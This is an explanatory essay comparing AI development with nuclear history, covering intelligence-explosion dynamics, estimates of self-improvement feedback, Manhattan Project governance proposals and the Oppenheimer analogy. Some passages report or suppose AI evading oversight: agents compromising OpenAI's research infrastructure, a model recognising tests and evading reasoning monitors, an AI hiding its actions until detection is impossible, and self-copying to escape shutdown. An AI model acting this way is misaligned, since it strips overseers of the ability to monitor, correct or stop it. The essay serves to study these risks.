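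In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of this kind. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on them takes over the work of designing them. After the first doubling, the AI designers would work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. Four years from the start, the speed would be infinite. Chip manufacturing is an obstacle to this, because it takes time however fast the designers think.

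Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, could get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and developing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. AI could greatly shorten many of these rounds, but each probably has a minimum length.

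He therefore suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before if each round still raises capability by the same proportion. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

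A pile that went from critical to prompt critical would behave somewhat like the middle of this sequence. The generation time would drop about a hundredfold, from a tenth of a second to a thousandth, and growth would speed up sharply as it dropped. But each generation of prompt neutrons would still take a thousandth of a second, so if k then held steady, growth would be exponential again. In this respect, Ord's explosion resembles a chain reaction more closely than the smooth equation with r above 1 does.

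His result also limits what people can conclude from measurements. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Under the usual equation, this acceleration means that r is above 1 and an asymptote lies ahead. But if the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year and still never become infinite. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the entire future course of growth, so nobody can confirm it or rule it out from a few months of data. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for training new models.

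In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he does not think that makes it safe. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* he points out that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and safety researchers, companies and governments would have much less time to respond.

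## Where does the comparison with a chain reaction mislead?

Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a nuclear chain reaction is about a single pile going from almost inert to highly reactive as it passes the critical point. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) warns that people who only vaguely remember the comparison may conclude that AI will improve as abruptly as explosives did. Nuclear weapons were one of the most abrupt advances in the history of technology. By Grace's figures, the strongest explosives were still less than twice as powerful as TNT in 1940. Five years later the best one was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 the figure had reached 5 million.

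Nuclear bombs were so much stronger than earlier ones because a nucleus stores far more energy than a chemical bond does. The pile's jump does not explain this difference, since older explosives also worked by chemical chain reactions. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 would release about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, and there is no energy source in nature between the two. Grace sees "no obvious analog in AI" for this. Somebody may yet find a method of building AI that is thousands of times better than the current ones, but criticality is no reason to expect it.

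The critical mass explains very little of the jump in explosive power, even though it ruled out small, feeble nuclear bombs. Grace argues that nobody knew fissile uranium had to be concentrated until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. Even if explosives had grown stronger gradually over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

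### Nobody has a good estimate of k for AI

Fermi could predict almost to the layer when his pile would go critical. Nobody can do that for AI. The closest attempt is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, who measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They multiply three quantities:

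- **What research effort yields.** AI companies have roughly tripled their research effort each year, and their algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. So 1 per cent more effort brings about 1 per cent more efficiency.
- **What efficiency yields.** A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 0.065 points.
- **What capability yields.** Each extra point raises research effort by perhaps 9 per cent.

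A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms therefore leads to a further improvement of about 0.6 per cent (0.065 × 9), so k is about 0.6. By the formula for a subcritical pile, 1 ÷ (1 − k), the loop would multiply the progress from people's own investment by a little more than two, without becoming self-sustaining. For k to reach 1, each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Because this k counts percentage gains, AI with k above 1 would improve faster than exponentially, unlike the reaction in the Chicago pile, even with a fixed number of people and chips.

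The 9 per cent is the weakest of the three numbers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in productivity for software engineers who used AI. Since then the company's models have gained 16 points, and its engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were very likely overestimating, and engineering is only part of research, so the true figure may be lower. But the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones.

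The first number is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure and no other change, k would be about 1.2. With their lowest estimate, which covers only small models and one stage of training, k would be about 0.2. In Chicago, a difference of about a tenth of one per cent in k determined whether the reaction died out or grew.

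Intelligence is also harder to measure than the number of neutrons. Ord points out that chess programs have improved steadily when measured by Elo rating but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI goes from failing at one task in a hundred to failing at none, its reliability rises from 99 per cent to 100, but the average number of tasks between its failures rises from a hundred to infinity.

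Some of this ignorance may be temporary. Early in 1939 physicists did not know k for uranium either. AI companies already hold much of the data that Cunningham and colleagues need, such as how they divide their spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI. But a good estimate of k today would not determine its value next year. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, whereas Fermi's pile kept nearly the same k until someone moved a rod or added a layer.

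### People decide where the effort goes

Unlike a neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus, researchers and chips can be put to other uses, and people decide which. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes people as still setting research priorities and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system. After discovering in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies in September to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

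Even if AI could sustain its own improvement, people could choose not to let it. But they would have to keep making that choice, and effort can easily move elsewhere. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. According to the company's figures, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 per cent over the following week, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. If one company slowed down, its rivals might make up for it in the same way.

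People's choices can also strengthen the loop. Better AI earns more money, which people can spend on more chips to make AI better still. By contrast, no one sold the heat from Fermi's pile to buy more uranium. Cunningham and colleagues expect that investors would probably put in more if self-sustaining progress became feasible, since the returns would be high.

### Chips and experiments

AI research takes both thought and experiments, and the experiments tie up large numbers of chips. Suppose a project needs six months of thinking and then six months of experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 6.6 months instead of twelve. Even if AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes six months, so faster thinking can at most double its speed.

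AI might get round a shortage of chips by designing smaller or better experiments. That depends on how far thought can replace computing power, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is well above 1, extra thought can largely make up for the shortage, but if it is close to 0, extra thought is useless without more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When they treated all computing power as alike, the estimate was 2.58. They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments need more computing power as the models grow. Under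 this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions. Better software alone might set off an intelligence explosion on the first estimate, but Whitfill and Wu find such an explosion fairly implausible on the second, because ideas would have to become easier to find as research advanced.

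The data are also limited to 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much of its research and development computing power that year on experiments as on final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if it stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort them, especially the second estimate.

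Cunningham and colleagues count shortages of computing power among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. They describe research suggesting that many advances in algorithms help mainly on very large computers. In the extreme case, capability would stop rising if companies stopped adding chips, however good the algorithms became. AI may also improve only some parts of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them free, the cost falls by half and stays there until somebody improves the other, so the spurt of growth ends. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, models when AI can take over human researchers' thinking but leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. An explosion that occurs in the model could therefore still stall in reality for lack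 of chips.

There are also forecasts of a speed-up. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The superforecasters' median was 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help.

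Nuclear explosions have limits too, since a bomb blows itself apart before all its fissile material has split. A shortage of chips would likewise limit how far an intelligence explosion could go, but the shortage would make the explosion harmless only if it took effect before AI became dangerous. None of these estimates can show that it would.

### Energy and aims

When a bomb's k goes well above 1, physics determines most of what follows. The energy is already in the uranium, and an engineer can calculate how much of it will be released. By contrast, any harm from a rise in AI capability depends on what the AI is trying to do and what it can affect. AI that became far more capable might do a great deal of good if it pursued aims people shared, and AI with bad aims might do great harm without ever improving itself.

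AI might also improve explosively at some tasks and not at others. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and programming. AI could then rapidly make its own algorithms more efficient but remain poor at work that is harder to check. That would limit its power over the world, though not necessarily to a safe level, since breaking into computer systems mostly requires programming.

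*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, makes a related objection. It calls equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack "a misleadingly simple analogy" and suggests nuclear winter instead, in which damage spreads through global systems in uncertain ways. This seems a better model for two of the examples it gives, disinformation and political polarisation. But it is criticising a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. That statement compared how much the dangers matter and did not claim that they work in the same way.

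Yudkowsky can accept all of this, because he uses the pile to explain how fast AI might improve and argues separately that its aims would be dangerous.

### What a pile cannot do

In some ways the comparison makes AI look safer than it may be. The graphite and uranium in Fermi's pile stayed where his team had put them, and only people could raise k. But AI that does research can change the design of its successor, including how good the successor is at research.

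An AI may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a neutron counter on a pile gives the same reading whether or not anyone is looking. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report on its newest models, in which GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This does not show that the model hid its research ability, but it makes test results harder to trust than the readings from Fermi's neutron counter.

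Finally, the uranium could not stop Fermi from putting the rods back, but an AI that had copied itself to other people's computers would keep running after its developers switched off their own. OpenAI's shutdown of the service it used for training worked, but the company first had to discover, in July, that agents had compromised its infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions.

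### Is a gradual approach reassuring?

If AI does have a threshold, weaker AI will come before it, and people might learn from that AI in time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that they would have the chance. He expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, and he expected the mediocre kind to be enough to transform the economy. As a test, he predicted that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, would double within four years before it ever doubled within one.

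Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the pace of progress matters. If progress is gradual, as Christiano expects, people will see that something enormous is happening, test AI that is slightly less capable than humans, and involve governments before the situation becomes desperate. If progress is sudden, they will have to prepare without that warning or those tests. Christiano himself gave sudden progress about a one-in-three chance.

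In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that slightly worse AI would come first but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He gave the example of the nuclear pile, saying that there was an almost critical pile before the critical one, but only "one hour earlier." He also argued that the Wright brothers' prototypes before their first aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower, and that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the technology in a human brain but much less than 10 per cent of the impact on the world.

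He also gave an example that applies only to something with aims. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing, because its operators would catch it, but that reason would disappear once it could hide everything. A small gain in ability could so produce a large change in behaviour. People might also see no warning in world output, because regulators could keep moderately capable AI, such as self-driving cars, out of most of the economy.

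Christiano argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few changes could unlock abilities that had never mattered to their survival. AI companies, by contrast, want useful products and will make any easy change that improves them, which should leave fewer large gains unused. Astral Codex Ten found this persuasive and did not give the chimpanzee comparison much weight. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, human evolution still shows that a small design change can bring a very wide range of new abilities. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how large the remaining easy gains in AI are.

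The pile supports both men, depending on what is measured. The neutron counter showed the reaction approaching, because its level settled higher and higher as k approached 1, but there was no useful power to notice, since the pile produced only half a watt even after it went critical. World output may likewise be the wrong measure for AI, and measuring how much AI contributes to AI research would give earlier warning. The hour in Yudkowsky's reply also depended on Fermi, who had the last rod pulled out in stages because he knew how close the pile was to going critical. AI developers who don't know their equivalent of k can't decide when to slow down in that way.

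Astral Codex Ten summarises Yudkowsky's view with a different nuclear comparison, in which a country either has the bomb or does not, and no slightly worse nuclear weapon comes first as a warning. Grace distinguished this sudden jump from criticality, and it needs its own evidence. The blog also warns of "reference class tennis", in which one side says AI will be fast like the bomb, the other says it will be slow like the Industrial Revolution, and neither comparison settles the question.

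### AI agents at OpenAI

There are now figures on how much AI research AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, covers research tasks that the company's staff handed to AI agents. Between March and October, the estimated share that agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives further figures from the same work. Success varied a great deal with the kind of task:

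| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 per cent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 per cent |
| Launching training runs | 35 per cent |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 per cent |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25 per cent |

These figures fit Christiano's prediction that mediocre AI researchers would come before great ones. They are weaker evidence about how close a threshold is. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the rise may not come from better AI. The success rate also can't be used as k, because it does not measure how much each completed task improves the next model. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, though one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought people were better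 at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

A loop well past its threshold should eventually make the models improve faster. During 2026, the work agents did for each OpenAI researcher rose about elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent time per day. The best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. There is no sign of a runaway so far, but a model takes months to develop, and the work that agents did in October may not yet have affected any model that OpenAI has tested.

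Faster progress would not prove that AI was driving it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024, before AI agents were doing much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up in three of four measures. Reasoning models seem to have caused it, and people came up with their method of working through a problem in steps before answering.

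It is also hard to judge how much a rising success rate speeds up research. If agents did 23 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1.3 times as fast. At 46 per cent, it would go 1.9 times as fast. With enough chips, it would go ten times as fast at 90 per cent and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. Progress could therefore speed up very suddenly as the agents' share neared 100 per cent, much as it would at a threshold, even if k never reached 1. How soon that happens depends on the tasks hardest to automate, which OpenAI expects to become the main bottlenecks. As of August, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents produced.

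## Who compares AI with the Manhattan Project, and to what end?

People who liken AI to the Manhattan Project are usually arguing about who should build it and how urgently, whereas the chain-reaction comparison is about how fast AI might improve. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that analysts have compared AI with more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that nuclear weapons appear to have become the dominant comparison. People with opposing aims use it. Some want the United States to reach AGI before China does, some want a government to take AGI away from private companies because it is dangerous, and some cite nuclear history as a reason not to race at all.

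### The case for building faster

In *IV. The Project*, a June 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast. He thinks that once officials grasp what superintelligence could do in a war, they will not leave it to a start-up, just as they would not have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects the leading AI companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power.

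Aschenbrenner expects AGI to follow the same pattern as the atomic bomb, with years of neglect and then a sudden rush. After Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted, Fermi waited months for a grant of just $6,000. The full effort began only when most of the scientists involved had come to believe a bomb was possible.

Aschenbrenner's essay also makes a safety case for a single national project. He thinks that private companies can't keep Chinese spies out and that competition could push them to race through an intelligence explosion. He argues that a national project with a clear lead could "spend some of our lead" on making AI safe. He is not confident that a government would do this competently, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

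Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the comparison to Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to offer multi-year contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which marks them as a national priority. It did not say how much funding the program should receive. It described AGI as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. In February 2025 the commission was still pressing for the project, according to Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

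In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for science. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump administration, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but never mentions AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and try to show within 270 days that the platform can work on one of them. The order provides no money of its own, but officials compared the mission in scale with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme, as McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*.

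### The case for building more safely

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also cites the commission's recommendation, but focuses on the concern that keeping very powerful AI safe and secure "may exceed the capabilities of the private sector". It points to a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that without government help, a company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI.

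*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case in stronger terms, describing the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. But it warns that "setting up and securing a national superintelligence project wouldn't be easy". People who argue for safety and people who argue for speed can therefore end up proposing much the same institution, a guarded national project, while disagreeing about what it should do with its lead.

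Others think a race would defeat its own purpose. Hatz describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would strike first because the other could still strike back. If one country tried to dominate the rest with superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage its data centres, and the fear of sabotage might stop it from trying. On this reasoning, a crash project would invite attack. Aschenbrenner also expects this danger, since he wants the government to defend the data centres against sabotage or outright assault.

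Levin and Maas warn that agreements on AI could break down before any project begins. Governments can easily support such agreements while AGI is remote and nobody knows how to build it. If a government came to believe that enough money would produce AGI within a few years, it would have a strong reason to break an agreement before its rivals did.

Aschenbrenner proposes offering other countries a share of the benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, is a discouraging precedent. It would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could easily see Aschenbrenner's offer the same way.

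According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go. The spending would include AI safety research, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. The Manhattan Project also kept some options open by developing uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time and trying several ways of enriching uranium. But these were all ways of building an atomic bomb, whereas RAND also wants to preserve the option of an agreement.

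### Money and people

The American bomb programme cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices, according to Ord's history. It spent only $15 million of this in the three years before General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942. At its peak in 1944, the programme took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. That was a great deal for one weapon, but the programme's total cost equalled only nine days of war spending, and the country spent three times as much on tanks.

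Today 0.4 per cent of GDP would be about $100 billion a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that this is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a data-centre venture by OpenAI and its partners. In one year, Stargate would spend more than twice what the whole Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation, and other AI companies are building data centres too.

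In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project was effectively beyond private firms. At the time, training OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost only an estimated $12 million. Companies have since raised the money, which weakens the case for a government crash programme to fund AGI. A government could still offer things that companies can't buy, such as protection by intelligence agencies and priority for scarce supplies.

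The workforces are harder to compare. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people in June 1944, roughly one in 500 American workers, and turnover was so high that about half a million worked on it at some point. Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 were scientists. Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers, because he expects AI to do most of the research.

Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went to industrial work. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, received 60 per cent of it, and the Los Alamos laboratory received 4 per cent. Money helped because the scientists had broken the problem into parts that many people could work on at once. Levin and Maas say such a problem has a large "surface area". If AGI still needs a few basic insights, its surface area is small and extra money will help much less. Ord adds that no country could have recruited many more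 elite scientists during the war, whatever it paid. A government AGI project would face the same limit, and would have to take most of its researchers from AI companies.

### Who is in charge, and of what?

The Manhattan Project was a government undertaking from the start. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this the most crucial fact about the project and says it makes the bomb and AI "polar opposites". The historian Adam Tooze draws the same contrast in a newspaper column, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*. He describes the wartime project as a model of state technocracy, whereas he sees AI as being in the hands of businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, who funded it first with their companies' own cash and now increasingly through Wall Street.

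Private firms did most of the work on the bomb, as they do on AI. The project used 125,000 contractors and only several thousand people from the military. But the contractors followed the army's plan and never owned a bomb, whereas AI companies choose their own goals and own the models they build. Aschenbrenner accepts that even the government project he envisions would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction.

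By late 2026 the American government had moved closer to the AI companies without taking them over. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. In the accord, the companies agreed to voluntary standards and to work with independent auditors. Days later, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. *Trump, mossa strategica*, in the Italian newspaper il Giornale, likened this to Roosevelt's decision in 1942 to put the army in charge of the bomb. Unlike the army, which had a weapon to build, the new body has the job of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces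 formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful on one point, the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that other people might use to harm millions. Aschenbrenner wants a government project partly because he does not trust "random CEOs" with such power. But his project could give that power to the president instead, and polls show most Americans are already uneasy about the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. He relies on courts, laws and officials who would refuse illegal orders, which have long restrained American governments but have never had to restrain one with superintelligence.

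The Manhattan Project and AI development also differ in who knows about them. Roosevelt's officials hid the bomb from most of Congress and even the vice president. Aschenbrenner would not repeat this, and suggests the Senate should confirm his project's leaders. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, but they sell their models to the public.

The Manhattan Project had a definite end product, and the Trinity test showed that it worked. A project to "acquire" AGI would have no such clear endpoint. The Cybernews survey showed that researchers can't even agree on whether AGI already exists. Genesis has even less of a single goal, since it is meant to make research more productive.

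Finally, the bomb's builders were at war and feared that Germany would get there first. Ord is surprised by how little the Americans and British did to check whether it might. The German programme didn't come close to running a reactor until early 1945, weeks before Allied troops overran it, so for much of the war the Americans were racing a rival that was far behind. The United States and China are competing but not at war, and each can learn a good deal about the other's AI from the models the other releases. They can therefore more easily find out how close the race is before deciding to speed up.

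### General-purpose technology and scarce inputs

A frequent objection to nuclear comparisons is that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is not a weapon and that its usefulness rises gradually with its performance, whereas even a crude old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. The article grants that superintelligence might bring a similar jump, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

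Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. The government built the first reactors, and private companies later ran power stations. Boeing developed bombers with the military and then used what it had learned to build airliners. He expects companies to develop civilian uses for superintelligence in the same way once the initial danger has passed.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can check that enrichment stays below that level. AI has no comparable threshold, since a system that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A government would therefore find it hard to reserve the dangerous uses for itself and leave the rest to business.

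A government may not need to control the whole AI industry. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, suggests that AGI could be "intelligence on tap", an ingredient in thousands of products. The armed forces could then keep their own uses secret while companies sold the underlying AI to everyone, as happens with most military technology. The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is therefore strong against a secret state monopoly, but weaker against a military programme that buys AI from companies. It also does not show that the most capable models are safe in private hands.

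Critics also say that AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. Computing power comes closest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero see this as a real similarity, since both a bomb and a leading AI model require a limited physical input. But AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China, and notes that better algorithms can get more out of fewer chips. Hatz, citing a study by Sastry and colleagues, adds that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that anyone can copy a model's weights once a company has released them.

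AI Frontiers expects chip controls to work much as control of uranium did: they can delay rivals but cannot keep a technology from them permanently. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Uranium that the Soviets seized in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, so the shortage had been slowing them down, but lower-grade ore was too common for anyone to control it for ever.

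### What leaked from Los Alamos

A national AGI project would also have to keep its secrets, which the Manhattan Project mostly failed to do. A Soviet official later estimated that spies had delivered about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb. In September 1941 Moscow received a summary of Britain's secret report on how to build a bomb, at about the time American scientists saw the report. By March 1943 the Soviets had learned that reactors could make plutonium for bombs. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Many of the spies acted out of conviction, and some were disgusted by offers of payment.

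Even the Manhattan Project's secrecy measures revealed information to the Soviets. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of leading physicists had vanished from the journals. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official account of the project. It then noticed that one sentence revealed a technical problem with reactors, and removed that sentence from the next edition. The Soviets compared the two editions line by line and found the missing sentence.

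Ord estimates that important ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He uses this estimate to argue against some people's proposal to make AI more powerful first and work on safety just before it reaches AGI. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he argues, rivals would be so close behind that there would be almost no time left for safety. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside capabilities research.

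Ord acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including networks of communist sympathisers in Western universities. Even with stolen ideas, the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, and historians often estimate that spying saved them only one or two years. AI is more vulnerable to theft, because someone who stole a model's weights would need enough chips to run it but would not have to develop it again.

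Aschenbrenner fears the same theft and concludes that AGI needs government security. Ord's evidence supports Aschenbrenner's concern about theft but counts against his plan to use a lead for safety work. The Americans did not know how much the Soviets had learned, and an AI project that overestimated its lead might pause for too long or rely entirely on safety work it had no time to finish.

### Can a comparison help if the cases differ?

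Hatz argues that nuclear history can supply concepts, warn against mistakes and make bold proposals respectable even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely alike. This is her reply to those who list differences between the two. Her review is good evidence that scholars use it in these ways, but weaker evidence that the results are sound, because she included only works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. She excluded works that made no recommendations or did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth.

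Her argument holds up well for concepts. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is useful even though data centres are not missiles, because it raises questions people can investigate, such as whether a country could detect a rival's bid for superintelligence and whether sabotage would stop it. People cannot answer these questions from the concept alone. Mutual assured destruction depended on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and nobody has shown that attacks on data centres would deter as reliably.

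To support a warning about AI, a nuclear analogy needs more similarity than Hatz suggests. Ord's lesson about secrecy applies to AI only if AI secrets leak in roughly the way bomb secrets did. That similarity seems likely, since both kinds of secret depend on a few experts whom foreign governments badly want to reach. Hatz is right that differences can also be instructive. Knowing how inspectors track uranium helps people see why software would be harder to track, though the evidence that it would be harder comes from studying software.

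Of all the uses of the analogy, making a proposal respectable requires the least similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. People who want international control of AI take encouragement from the plans for nuclear control after 1945, and the commission used the Manhattan Project to support a race. Both precedents show that governments have taken drastic steps before. But to choose between international control and a race, people still need to know how close AGI is, how far behind China is and whether anyone can make AGI safe, and they can't learn that from the 1940s.

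## What does the Oppenheimer comparison say about scientists' responsibility?

Scientists do much of the work of building AI, whoever is in charge of it, and some of them think AI could cause human extinction. Since 2023 people have often compared them with Oppenheimer, who is famous for building the atomic bomb and then agonising over it. But people who speak of an "Oppenheimer moment" rarely say which moment they mean. He led the design of the bomb, helped plan its use, later spoke of it as a sin, opposed the hydrogen bomb and then changed his mind.

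### How the phrase caught on

In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers. *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that a part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." When people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," but he had stopped saying that by 2023.

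Oppenheimer made his original remark about the hydrogen bomb in 1954, at the hearing that ended his career as a government adviser. He had opposed a crash programme to build the weapon in 1949, but he dropped his opposition after a much better design appeared in 1951. He testified that scientists argue about what to do with an invention only after they have made it work, as they had with the atomic bomb. That order left time for an argument in 1945, because a finished bomb does nothing until somebody drops it. If the danger is that people lose control of an AI, an argument that starts once the AI works may start too late.

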